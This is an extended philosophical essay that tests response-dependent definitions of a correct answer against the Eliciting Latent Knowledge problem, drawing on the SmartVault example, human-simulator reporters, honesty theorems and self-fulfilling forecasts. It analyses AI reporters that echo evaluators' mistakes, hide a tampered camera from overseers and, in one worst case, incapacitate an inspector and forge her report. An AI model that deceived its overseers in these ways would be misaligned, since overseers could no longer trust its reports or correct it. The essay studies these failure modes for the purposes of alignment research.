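Pettit's account of "red" also starts from our actual responses, but uses them only to fix which property the word refers to. In Saul Kripke's example, people once used the length of a metal bar in Paris to fix what "one metre" refers to. If someone had heated the bar then, it would have been longer than a metre, but the length we call a metre would have been the same. Similarly, our responses can pick out redness even though whether a thing is red doesn't depend on them.

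On both Pettit's account and the rigidified definition, grass stays green after the surgery, and a tomato would have been red in a world without eyes. They differ on what redness is. On the rigidified definition, being red is having the power to look red to people like us, while on Pettit's account it might be having a certain kind of surface. Suppose a stone has a different kind of surface from other red things but affects our eyes in the same way. The stone is red on the rigidified definition, but on Pettit's account it may only look red, as fool's gold only looks like gold.

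His account also avoids the actual-case definition's problem of explaining how the judges learn about w. The chameleon in the dark is green because of its pigment, whether or not any judge knows about it.

But this is an account of what colour words refer to, and it doesn't define truth by what judges say. We could try to treat "true" the same way. Perhaps we learned the word from statements that people still agreed on after checking, and it refers to whatever property explains their agreement. A realist could accept this and say that the property is correspondence with the facts. Ideal judges would then help us recognize truths without making anything true.

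### What the judges have to be told

From the judges' point of view, w is one of countless possible situations, and the chameleon in the dark is green in some and brown in others. They can't visit w to find out its colour there. If we add to C that they know the truth about w, we are using truth to define truth. Yates's defence of circular definitions doesn't apply here, because it covers only cases where the defined word reappears in a description of what somebody judges, whereas the information the judges receive must actually be true.

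Suppose instead that we give the judges a description of w. If it includes the statement that the chameleon is green, they can only repeat it. If it leaves out the colour but includes the arrangement of the pigment, they can work out the colour. The description must still be accurate about the pigment, but that may be acceptable in a definition of colour, since we are explaining truths about colours in terms of truths about something else. Similarly, in ethics, we tell the squash player's adviser about the anger and the racquet, and she judges what the player should do.

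A definition of all truth can't rely on other truths in this way. On that definition, the statement about the pigment is true only if ideal judges would judge that it holds of w. To judge this, they would need accurate information about w, and the definition would then have to explain what makes that information accurate. A defender can stop the regress by taking some truths for granted and defining only the rest by ideal judgment. This would suit Wright, who wanted to treat each subject separately, but it gives up the view that every truth is what ideal inquirers would believe.

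A better reply is that nobody has to tell the judges anything. The judge who counts the beans can say that if she had stayed away, the owner would have thrown out the same beans without counting them, and nobody would ever have formed a view about the number. In saying this, she describes w, relying only on ordinary evidence about the jar and the owner's plans. We reason like this all the time, as Maria did about the train she missed.

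This works well when the judge's presence is the only important difference between the two situations, but less well the more we idealize her. If people capable of knowing every relevant fact could exist only after a very different history, that history may contain nothing that corresponds to the owner of the jar or to our chameleon. "What would have happened without us" would then describe some situation without ideal judges, but not necessarily ours.

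Even a modest judge's conclusion about the jar is a subjunctive conditional, and she has to get it right. If all truth is what ideal judges would say, then the verdict of ideal judges about *her* situation makes that conditional true, and those judges would have to know what her situation was like.

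## Correct AI answers as what a human who learned the model's concepts would say

The proposal about AI systems avoids the regress of judges because it takes for granted what a system has computed and defines only which answers to our questions are correct. It responds to the question of how to get an AI system to report what it has learned about events that people can't see, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) raised in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

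### The vault and the two reporters

Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera but don't know how to work the machinery, so an AI system works it for them. Its main part is a predictor, a model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people.

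A forecast can look good even when the diamond is gone, because the actions might have replaced it with a fake or put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture because of the screen, its computation must somehow depend on the screen. This information about the screen is the predictor's latent knowledge. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes extracting it with a reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

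The obvious way to train a reporter is on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, but it might not then answer honestly in harder cases. To show how, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, which are sets of variables joined by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities for their values. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's points and picks the matching value of the human's variable. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a human would conclude from them.

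Both reporters give the same answers in the training scenes, so we can't tell from their scores which one training will produce. If the people labelling the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator scores better because it copies the mistake. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest held in early 2022, compare two worlds in which the camera shows the same thing. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. The human simulator reports that the diamond is there in both worlds, while the direct translator reports this only in the first.

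The human simulator is also a counterexample to a simple response-dependent definition. If the correct answer were whatever attentive people would say after watching the video, the human simulator would always be correct, even when the diamond is in the robber's bag. Watching the video doesn't put people in a good enough position to judge, so a defender of response-dependence has to describe a better one.

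### Two formulas

Christiano expressed the difference between the two ways of answering in a pair of formulas. Let S be the set of possible histories of the world as the human conceives it, each a sequence of events. P gives her probability for each history before she observes anything. Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and ω is the one she receives. O(s) is the observation that history s would produce. Finally, "Answer" is a function that takes a question q and a set of probabilities over histories, and returns an answer in ordinary language. An ideal reasoner with the human's model of the world would answer as follows:

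*HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))*

The vertical bar means "given that". She rules out every history that would not have produced this video, adjusts her probabilities for the rest, and answers accordingly.

The AI system has its own histories S′, probabilities P′ and function O′, but the same set of possible observations Ω. The intended answer also needs a function c, which translates each of the system's histories into one of the human's:

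*IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))*

To compute IntendedAnswer, the system infers which of its own histories could have produced the video, and c assigns their probabilities to the corresponding human histories. Suppose the video shows a diamond on the pedestal. The human assigns 99% probability to histories in which the diamond is safe, so HumanAnswer is "yes". The system has a more accurate model of the machinery and assigns 90% to histories in which a fake has replaced the diamond. If c translates these into human histories in which the diamond is gone, IntendedAnswer is "no".

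The second formula doesn't tell us how to choose c. We could translate a history s′ by predicting the video it would produce and asking which human histories best explain that video. Call this translation d:

*d(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))*

If we use d instead of c, the history with the fake becomes mostly a history with a safe diamond, which is the human simulator's mistake. Both functions turn the system's histories into human ones, and both fit the simple scenes where people can check the answers. We can't use the formula to show that c translates correctly and d does not, because it takes the correct translation as given.

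### The case for an informed human

One approach is to look for a feature that distinguishes the right reporter without asking anyone to judge. For example, the direct translator might be simpler because it doesn't need a complete model of how humans reason. Christiano and colleagues replied that the human simulator's complexity depends only on the human's model, while translation can become more complicated as the predictor grows. Favouring the faster reporter has a similar problem. Favouring a reporter that reads only the early steps of the predictor's computation can also fail, for instance when a robber steals only if undetected.

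Some entrants to the contest suggested using continuity to tell the direct translator from the human simulator. Suppose robbers put up a screen in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the camera misses the movement. The direct translator's answers hardly change, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". The Alignment Research Center objected that the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" into a sentence barely changes what the predictor stores but may completely change the situation it describes, so the direct translator's answers could jump as well. Even a feature that always picked out the right reporter would only be a sign of correctness. We would trust it because it gave the right results in cases where we already knew what had happened.

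The alternative is to improve the judge, which Christiano and colleagues considered as a way to get better training labels. One option is for the person operating the vault to try to fool the people watching and then label the scene herself. She knows which weakness in the camera's software she exploited, while the observers may have thought only of others. But a reporter could check for every weakness a human might think of and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

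AI assistants could therefore help people to learn more, for example by proposing hypotheses and running experiments. The paper assumed for the sake of argument that such assistants would be honest, but objected to the amount of computation this approach could require. The predictor learns by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Gradient descent may discover things that ordinary science could discover only with far more computation. For instance, a model that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The paper sought a method that added little to the computation needed to train the system.

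Their third strategy was for people to adopt the best Bayes net available. A speculative procedure called imitative generalization would search for the changes to the human's own net that most improve her predictions. The difficulty, called ontology mismatch, is that the best net may have no variable corresponding to "diamond" or "robber". A person who adopted it could predict the video very well and have no idea how to say whether the diamond was still there. The system might represent the world as atoms where we see solid objects, but they worried most about messier cases, in which its internal states don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

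These judges fail either because they don't know something that the predictor has learned or because they have lost the concepts in which we ask our questions. A person who learned the system's concepts and kept her own would have neither problem. This suggests the definition:

*An answer to a question is correct if and only if a human would give it if she had learned the concepts in which the AI system represents the world.*

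The strongest argument for this definition is that we need a standard for questions no one understands well enough to label by hand, and it provides one. The standard applies even if nobody ever learns the model's concepts, so the definition avoids the objection about cost, which matters only if we have to carry out the training. It also explains why the translation d is wrong, since someone who could follow the predictor's computation as far as the fake would not say that the diamond was safe. And it doesn't require a general theory of how the system's concepts relate to ours. Bilingual people can often tell that a translation is wrong without a theory of translation, and someone fluent in both sets of concepts might be able to do the same.

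Christiano and colleagues gave a reason to think that people could acquire this fluency. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, enough computing power to run it, and the program that turns the simulation into pictures of us walking around. Discovering the code's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by running the code next to the pictures, we might learn much faster which parts correspond to familiar things. They suggested that the right correspondence might "click into place" once we found it, perhaps after only a few years.

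People have felt sure of wrong interpretations, so the feeling that something has clicked isn't enough to show that a correspondence is correct. The authors weren't satisfied with it either, and wanted to describe how people would recognise a correct correspondence for any Bayes net they received. They didn't expect to have time to run the procedure, but wanted to convince themselves that a team with enough time could. Their approach is close to the definition, because it also appeals to what people would conclude after a process that may never happen. But they assumed that there was a correct correspondence and were looking for a way to recognise it.

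### What Christiano and colleagues required

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires that the trained system not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another, rather than defining a correct answer as what an informed human would say. The system may therefore give a false answer if it has made an honest mistake. The report has no formal definition of "knows" but lists signs of it. For example, the question is about something in the outside world whose effects people roughly understand, the system can predict how people use the relevant words, and some feature of its computation reliably varies with the thing in question and helps it predict well. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly because it has represented the fake would show all these signs.

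They also limited the problem to what they called narrow elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and whose right answer "would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world". "Is the diamond in the vault?" is such a question if a robber has driven away with the diamond, but it may not be if a machine has taken the diamond apart and built a new one from the same atoms. The informed judge in this phrase only determines which questions the method has to answer, and the phrase doesn't explain what makes an answer to them right.

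Human judgment has another role in their work. They did not expect to have a formal definition of the problem until someone had solved it, and wrote that until then "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". Here the judges are researchers discussing an imagined case. They know that the robber has the diamond because they set up the case that way, so they judge only whether a proposed training method has clearly failed.

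The authors also did not say how to interpret the word "would". They listed specifying counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, among the problems they were not addressing. They thought some of these problems would probably come up again in solving the one they were working on.

The paper's border cases show that an informed human would sometimes disagree with the answers it favors. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the system's model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. The paper's tentative answer is yes, because something real caused the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a poisoner had chosen the victims instead, the answer would be no. But a human who had learned about viruses would probably say in either case that there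 is no such thing as miasma. The paper considers the concept of miasma too vague for such a case to count against a training method. Still, the function c answers someone in her present concepts, while the proposed definition requires the answer she would give after learning better ones.

A similar gap appears when the concepts are not mistaken. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in his brain make him say 7. If people have no concept of such machines, the authors were content for the system to report that he chose at random. A human who had learned the system's concepts would mention the machines, so the definition asks for more than narrow elicitation does. But if the machines make Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, the authors did not want the system to say that he answered from what he learned at school, because people understand that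 explanation and it is false.

### A chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues thought that narrow questions might be enough to guide even a very powerful system. If it keeps people safe and leaves them room to become wiser, they can decide the harder questions later. But choosing between actions now sometimes means judging futures that we don't yet have the concepts to judge. The authors sketched a way to do this:

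1. The AI system considers various actions, and each leads to a possible future. These futures contain people to whom someone today might hand over the judgment, such as herself tomorrow.
2. She asks the system ordinary questions about these people, such as whether they have eaten and whether anyone has hurt them. She then picks the one she would most like to decide for her, H₁.
3. H₁ picks a delegate H₂ from the same range of futures, H₂ picks H₃, and so on. The system predicts their choices, since most of these people don't exist yet.
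4. After many steps, the system chooses its action now according to how much it predicts that the last delegate would like it.

Nobody in the chain has to foresee the distant future. If locking the door tonight means tomorrow's self gets dinner, and leaving it open means she goes hungry, today's person can choose on that basis alone. Later delegates will have learned more and can judge larger questions.

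This is a response-dependent definition of a good action, with the last delegate as judge. Like the advice model of reasons, it separates the judge from the person whose life she judges. The human who evaluates a future is meant to be someone other than the people living in it, because otherwise the system could do well by making those people easy to please.

Defining correct answers in the same way would be circular. The delegates choose by asking the system about meals and injuries, so the procedure works only if the system already answers such questions correctly. The procedure was presented as something to do after solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

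Even for judging actions, it is still difficult to choose the judge. Suppose someone sees a ten-second advertisement designed by an expert manipulator, and five years later she decides to devote her life to making paperclips. At no point does she notice anything wrong. One proposal is to compare her with versions of herself who saw other advertisements that would have seemed just as acceptable to her beforehand. Nearly all of them think the paperclips are a bad idea, so we can discount her judgement. But suppose people can think clearly only in a particular mixture of air, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad without anyone noticing. If we trust the majority, we will discount the only sane version. The proposal therefore includes a presumption in favour of conditions like those to which people are adapted. This resembles Wright's normal conditions for judging colour, except that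 someone has to work out which changes in conditions would harm people's thinking.

### Honesty without a human judge

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, made the problem precise without defining correct answers by human judgment. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra variables for an agent's decisions and for the score that it tries to maximise. One diagram, M\*, describes how the environment really works. Another, Mᴬ, describes how the agent believes it works. An answer "Y has the value y" is truthful if Y does have the value y. It is honest if no other value seems more likely to the agent, or for every possible value ŷ:

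*Prᴬ(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)*

Prᴬ is probability according to the agent's own diagram. If the agent gives 40% to sunshine, 35% to rain and 25% to fog, its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it thinks sunshine has less than a 50% chance. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee repeats a rare mistake by linesmen who are right 99% of the time.

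Friedl and colleagues then proved that sufficiently capable agents are honest exactly when they are truthful. Their proof uses an earlier theorem that an agent that performs well enough under many changes to its environment must have learned approximately how that environment works. The result holds for almost all environments that satisfy certain assumptions. The agent's observations must determine the value of Y, the best action must vary with the state of the environment, and the agent's answer must affect only its own score. This last assumption excludes cases in which giving an answer changes the fact in question.

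Their other results concern training in which an evaluator gives the agent a score of 1 if its answer matches her own best guess and 0 otherwise. If she makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then an agent with the highest possible score will repeat them, saying what she believes even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general version of the human simulator.

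They also considered an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an engineer might label code as correct or incorrect, and make no mistakes on the simple code used for training. An agent that has learned to recognise correct code and one that has learned to predict her labels will get identical training scores, and will give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for her to notice. If the training method doesn't favour some agents with optimal scores over others, it may produce either.

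The theorem shows only that training isn't guaranteed to succeed, not that it will fail, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. It also doesn't apply to methods that favour one kind of agent for reasons other than its score. Christiano and colleagues were looking for such methods when they considered penalising complexity or computing time.

The theorem requires an evaluator who would go wrong in some situation. If a human who had learned the system's concepts would always be right, an agent that copied her answers everywhere would always be truthful, and the theorem wouldn't apply. But she isn't available for training, and developers can score answers only on the basis of what they themselves observe. Her answers therefore give developers a standard to aim at, but not a method for training a system that meets it.

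Friedl and colleagues assumed that the developers and the agent share the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. "The diamond is in the vault" would then already have a definite meaning in the agent's model. This sets aside the difficulty that makes a human who learned the model's concepts seem necessary. They acknowledged that without this assumption the problem might be hard even to define, because it is unclear what an honest answer would be about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

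### What a correct translation would be

The central question in *ELK Thought Dump* (Demski, 2022) is what makes a statement in one model of the world mean the same as a statement in another. We need to answer it to decide whether a reporter translates correctly.

Demski began with the view that a belief is true if it corresponds to reality, as a map corresponds to a territory. An interpreter who could see all of reality could check whether the predictor's beliefs match it, but we would first have to choose an ontology by deciding whether reality appears to the interpreter as particles, fields or something else. He preferred to imagine one ordinary thinker, Alice, judging the beliefs of another, Bob. Alice can compare Bob's beliefs only with her own, so if she is mistaken about the world, she will be mistaken about which of his beliefs are true.

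Even this comparison needs a common language. If Alice and Bob are facing each other, the window on her left is on his right, but both can agree that it is to the west. Demski called descriptions like "to the west" a third-person perspective. A predictor that learns only to forecast its own observations doesn't need one, so a reporter has to translate the predictor's knowledge into the perspective humans share.

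Demski used Robert Nozick's account of knowledge to explain what makes such a translation good. On this account, you know that p if p is true, you believe it, you would not believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true. Demski thought the word "would" caused trouble. Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a long row and concludes that the last one will fall. If we imagine someone reaching in to hold up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it had seen only the push. If we read "would" this way, the predictor doesn't know that the last domino will fall. Demski therefore replaced the subjunctive conditional with a conditional probability. Given that the predictor expects the last domino to fall, the domino very probably will fall, and that is what we need to know to rely on the predictor.

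This led him to a proposal that comes close to defining correct answers by an informed human. Let P_H be the probabilities that a human would have if she reasoned perfectly from her own model of the world, and let t be a complete record of the predictor's computation. For any statement X, the reporter should then give the probability:

*P_H(X | t)*

In Christiano's formula for the human's answer, the human has only the video as evidence. In this proposal, she has a record of everything the predictor computed, so a computation that represents a hacked camera can change her answer. She uses the record as evidence, much as a doctor uses a blood test, without learning the system's concepts or giving up any of her own. The proposal also uses a conditional probability where the informed-human definition uses "would".

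Demski admitted that the proposal sounds a bit absurd, because it asks people to look at the predictor and see what they can work out. He argued that no reporter we could rationally trust would do better. If there is a good reason to prefer another reporter, and human reasoning could find it, then a human who reasoned perfectly would already have taken it into account. If human reasoning could never find such a reason, then from our point of view the other reporter is only lucky. He concluded that any counterexample would have to be a borderline case in which the predictor "knows" something but no argument shows that its belief tracks the truth.

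The argument is persuasive about which reporter we should trust, but a reporter that is right by luck still gives correct answers. The argument also depends on human reasoning being sound in the long run, and Demski agreed that it would do little to reassure anyone who doubts this. The problem of translation remains too, because to learn from the record, the human must already have some idea of what the world might be like if the predictor's concepts describe it, and whether such a world would contain a diamond. Demski raised this problem for third-person perspectives in general. He also noted that a perfect reasoner might work out consequences of a plan that the predictor never had, although the task was only to report what the predictor knows.

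In the discussion below Demski's essay, one participant connected the problem to a pragmatism like Peirce's, in which knowledge is what scientists eventually agree on. A pragmatist could rule out on principle the cases in which a predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science, which are the cases that led Christiano and colleagues to reject labels from people who had learned all the science they could be taught at an affordable cost. Ruling them out would not protect the diamond, because a robber could still steal it using a method that no scientific community would ever understand.

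## Whether learning the model's concepts changes the facts in question

The informed-human definition of a correct answer refers to a situation in which someone has learned the AI system's concepts, which nobody has done. Some facts about the vault may be different in that situation. Whether they are depends on the question and on who is trying to deceive whom.

Suppose a robber corrupts the camera's memory so that the camera keeps showing a diamond on its pedestal, and then takes the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagined an attack of this sort, which uses a fact about transistors to make memory fail in conditions that look innocuous to people. The robber got his plan from another AI system, and no human, including him, understands the principle behind it. The predictor, which forecasts what the camera will show, correctly forecasts a diamond because it represents the attack. The overseer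 sees a diamond on her screen and thinks it is safe.

We can put six questions to the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions about what the predictor knows:

1. Is the diamond in the vault, given that the robber would have taken it whoever was watching?
2. Is the diamond in the vault, given that he steals only if he expects to go undetected?
3. Does any overseer know that someone tampered with the camera?
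4. Has anyone misled the overseer?
5. Does the plan rest on a principle that no human understands?
6. Will the team shut the system down tomorrow?

The team suspects nothing, so the true answer to the last question is no, at least until somebody answers it. An overseer who had learned the predictor's concepts would have noticed the attack and had the system shut down. On the simple subjunctive definition, the correct answer is what she would say about her own situation. The provisoed definition applies only where there is such an overseer. On the actual-case definition, the correct answer is what she would say about the actual situation.

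| Question | True answer | Simple subjunctive | Provisoed | Actual-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diamond in the vault? (robber ignores overseers) | No | No: right | No verdict | No: right |
| 2. Diamond in the vault? (robber avoids detection) | No | Yes: wrong | No verdict | No: right |
| 3. Does any overseer know of the tampering? | No | Yes: wrong | No verdict | No: right |
| 4. Has anyone misled the overseer? | Yes | No: wrong | No verdict | Yes: right |
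| 5. Does the plan rest on a principle no human understands? | Yes | No: wrong | No verdict | Yes: right |
| 6. Will the team shut the system down tomorrow? | No, if the team hears no answer | Yes: wrong | No verdict | No: right until the team hears it |

The provisoed definition makes no mistakes because it gives no verdicts, but developers need a standard for the reporter's answers now.

The simple definition gets the first question right because the diamond would be gone whatever the overseer had learned. It fails on knowledge, deception and understanding for the same reason it failed on the uncounted grains of sand. An overseer who had learned the concepts would know about the tampering, would not be fooled by the picture and would understand the principle herself, so her answers would be true of her situation but false of ours.

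The proposed definition fails on the claim about the principle because it requires the judge to know too much. An ordinary engineer might discover that the camera's memory fails whenever the robber's device is near it, and that nothing in known physics explains why. She could then correctly say that the plan rests on a principle no human understands. But the definition requires a person who has learned all of the system's concepts, including the ones that explain the attack, and that person would understand the principle.

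### The robber who avoids detection

The example of the careful robber comes from Christiano and colleagues, who used it as an objection to favouring reporters that read only the early steps of the predictor's computation. When the robber tampers with the camera, it may still be unclear whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that no human will think he has. A reporter that scores better by answering early can therefore stop reading at that point and answer that the diamond is safe. The numbers below and the use of the robber to test a definition of correct answers are this report's additions.

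Suppose a thief steals the diamond if the chance of detection is under 5% and otherwise stays at home. With the actual overseer on duty, the chance is 1%, so he steals it. With an overseer who had learned the predictor's concepts, the chance would be 95%, so he would stay at home. That overseer would find the diamond on its pedestal and say so. The simple definition therefore makes "yes" the correct answer to whether the diamond is in the actual vault, which is empty.

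Choosing an overseer who has learned less does not help. Let *d* be the chance that she would detect a theft, and suppose that she never raises a false alarm. If *d* is below 5%, the robber steals, but she almost always misses the theft and says that the diamond is safe. If *d* is 5% or more, he doesn't steal, and she correctly says that the diamond is safe. So however much she learns, the chance that she says the diamond is safe is more than 95%.

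### Learning the concepts after the theft

A defender of the simple definition could object, as with Maria's missed train, that we have changed too much of the past. We could instead suppose that the overseer acquires the concepts in an instant on the morning after the theft. The robber had no warning, so the diamond is gone, and she can tell. She also answers the other questions correctly if we put dates on them: last night no overseer knew about the tampering, the picture misled the one on duty, and no human understood the principle.

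This reply works for past events, but only if we suppose a small miracle in which someone learns the concepts instantly. Real learning might take years, and a robber could hear about such a long training programme and act differently.

Many of the overseer's questions are also about future events. The system forecasts the results of possible plans before it carries one out, and she wants to know tonight whether the diamond will be there in the morning. If she learned the concepts in time to answer, she would be on duty with that knowledge when the robber came, which could change whether the diamond is stolen. We could instead imagine her learning the concepts the next day, but that doesn't work for questions about all future time. Suppose nobody will ever work out how the attack was done. The true answer to "Will anyone ever understand it?" is then "no", but she would say "yes" whenever we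 imagine her learning the concepts.

### Judging from a fixed record

The actual-case definition avoids the problem of timing because the judge doesn't have to be in the vault's world at all. She does need accurate information about it, but developers can copy the video, the actions and the predictor's internal state, and we can imagine giving her the copy. This gives a more exact form of the definition. Let *w* be the situation we are asking about:

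*An answer to a question about w is correct if and only if a human who had learned the system's concepts and studied the record of w would give that answer about w.*

The judge can take years to learn the concepts and rerun the predictor on the same inputs as often as she likes. None of this affects the night of the theft, when the robber's chance of detection is still 1%. She sees that the predictor represented corrupted memory and a missing diamond, so she says that the diamond is gone. She also sees from the record that the overseer in *w* lacked her training, so she can say that the picture misled that overseer even though it would not mislead her.

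The causal diagrams that Friedl and colleagues use show why this works. An arrow into someone's decision represents information she has when she makes it. One of their examples is Neptune. Astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle looked for it through a telescope in September 1846. In the diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision, but there is no arrow from Galle to Neptune. Giving a judge the record likewise adds only arrows that lead to her. Putting her on duty in the vault is different, because it adds an arrow from the overseer's abilities to the robber's decision, which in turn has an arrow to the diamond.

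Suppose the team actually sent its records to trained reviewers, and the robber heard about this and stayed home. The reviews would have changed what happened in *w*. But the record would show an untouched diamond, and the reviewers would correctly say it was there. The fixed-record reading therefore allows people to react to the possibility of review. It requires only that the judge assess what actually happened, including those reactions.

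Christiano and colleagues, whose chain of delegates relies on a similar separation, note that the evaluator may want different things from the people whose lives she is evaluating. This complication matters less in the diamond case, because people who disagree about what is good can still agree about whether a vault is empty.

### What the record leaves out

Suppose that on Monday an off-duty overseer recognises the attack from something she once read but tells nobody. On Tuesday the same attack happens and no overseer recognises it. The predictor learns to forecast the camera's picture, which the overseer's private thought doesn't affect, so the thought may leave no trace in the predictor's state. If the predictor's records of the two nights are identical, the judge will give the same answer for both when asked whether any overseer knew. The correct answer is "yes" for Monday and "no" for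 Tuesday, so the judge must be wrong about one of them.

The argument applies to any fact that the record doesn't settle. Friedl and colleagues call a variable knowable if, whatever the agent observes, only one value still has nonzero probability. The fixed-record definition is safe when the answer is knowable from the record in this sense and the judge reasons well. The record distinguishes many pairs of situations that look the same on video, but it may not distinguish them all. We could add to the record until it settled every question, but then it would have to contain the answers, and the judge would only read them out.

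The definition also assumes the record is genuine. Christiano and colleagues considered sending a person to inspect the vault, but worried that in the worst case the system would incapacitate her and write her report itself. A copy of the predictor's state is harder to fake if developers make it themselves, but someone still has to make sure it is accurate.

A defender could sensibly let the judge answer "the record doesn't settle it", but then no answer about whether Monday's overseer recognised the attack is correct, even though she did. Alternatively, the defender could define the correct answer as the one that the system's information best supports. That would satisfy Christiano and colleagues, who allow honest mistakes. But it is a standard for honest reporting, not for correct answers, since a reporter could meet it and still be wrong.

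A change in what the judge's words mean is a separate problem, and keeping the record fixed doesn't prevent it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best model for a person to adopt might keep her old variables but change their meaning, which they thought was as bad as losing them, and worse if she didn't notice. Suppose that after her training she uses "diamond" for anything that looks like a diamond to a camera. When she studies the record of a night on which a robber left a fake, she says that the diamond is in the vault. Her learning changed nothing in the vault, but she is no longer answering our question. To separate the two problems, we can first keep the scene fixed and change only what the judge has learned. If her answer becomes wrong, the cause is a change in her, perhaps in what her words mean. We can then let the scene respond to her learning, and if the diamond's location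 changes, we have the conditional fallacy.

### Answers that change what people do

The question about tomorrow's shutdown is a problem even if the judge has a perfect record, because the team hears the answer. Suppose the team distrusts reassurance. If the reporter answers that the team won't shut the system down, they wonder why it is so confident, inspect the camera, find the corrupted memory and shut the system down. If it answers that they will, each of them assumes that a colleague is handling it, and nobody does anything. Whichever answer the reporter gives turns out to be false. A more trusting team would find "no" reassuring and "yes" alarming, so either answer would come true.

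The actual-case definition has to specify which situation the judge assesses, because the situation can depend on whether the reporter answers "yes" or "no". An answer is correct when given if the judge would give the same answer about the situation in which the reporter gives it. Neither answer is correct for the distrustful team, and both are correct for the trusting team. The judge correctly describes each situation, but this doesn't tell the reporter which answer to give.

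Such cases are not rare. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of forecasts that influence what they forecast, overstates how often this happens by claiming it occurs whenever a model makes a prediction about people. A forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing. But developers want a reporter because they intend to act on its answers.

Giving probabilities helps in some cases. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of a shutdown if the reporter announces the probability *p*. The announcement is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*. Suppose the distrustful team becomes steadily less likely to act as the announced probability rises, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*. Announcing 0% makes the chance 90%, and announcing 100% makes it 10%, but announcing 50% makes it 50%. Whenever *f* has no jumps, at least one announcement is correct, because *f*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0 or positive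 at *p* = 1, so it must be zero somewhere. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig 2026) reports that Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Simon proved results of this kind in 1954, in reply to claims that correct public predictions were impossible.

If the outcome jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast to announce. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid example. If forecasters put the chance of many infections above one half, the government imposes distancing and there are few. If they put it at one half or lower, the government does nothing and there are many. Every possible forecast is wrong. But forecasters can correctly say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it, whichever the government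 chooses. This works because the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, so once that decision is specified, the forecast makes no difference.

For the vault, this suggests asking what would happen if the system carried out a particular plan. If the answer is that the diamond would disappear, the overseer may reject the plan, but the answer is still correct about what the plan would have done. Boeken and colleagues call a correct forecast about an option that nobody takes "counterfactually correct", to distinguish it from one that observation could confirm. The method doesn't help with the shutdown, because there we asked what the team will decide, and a forecast that assumes a decision can only restate it.

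Another response is to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an AI system that does this, called a counterfactual oracle. A subsystem occasionally hides the oracle's answer from its users, and the oracle always predicts the future as if its answer will be hidden. It therefore has no incentive to make a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which introduced the design, tested it on the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. Suppose a company would earn 100 if nobody saw the prediction. A perfect counterfactual oracle predicts 100, and publishing this raises the profit to 70 + 60 = 130. The only prediction that would stay correct after publication is 175, since 70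 plus 60% of 175 is 175.

Heitzig objects that once we read the oracle's answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false, so the answer describes the wrong world. He is right if we want to know what will actually happen. But *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that when we ask about future risks, we want to use the prediction to prevent what it describes. "If nobody reads this, the robber will take the diamond tonight" can be a correct and valuable answer if we understand it as a conditional.

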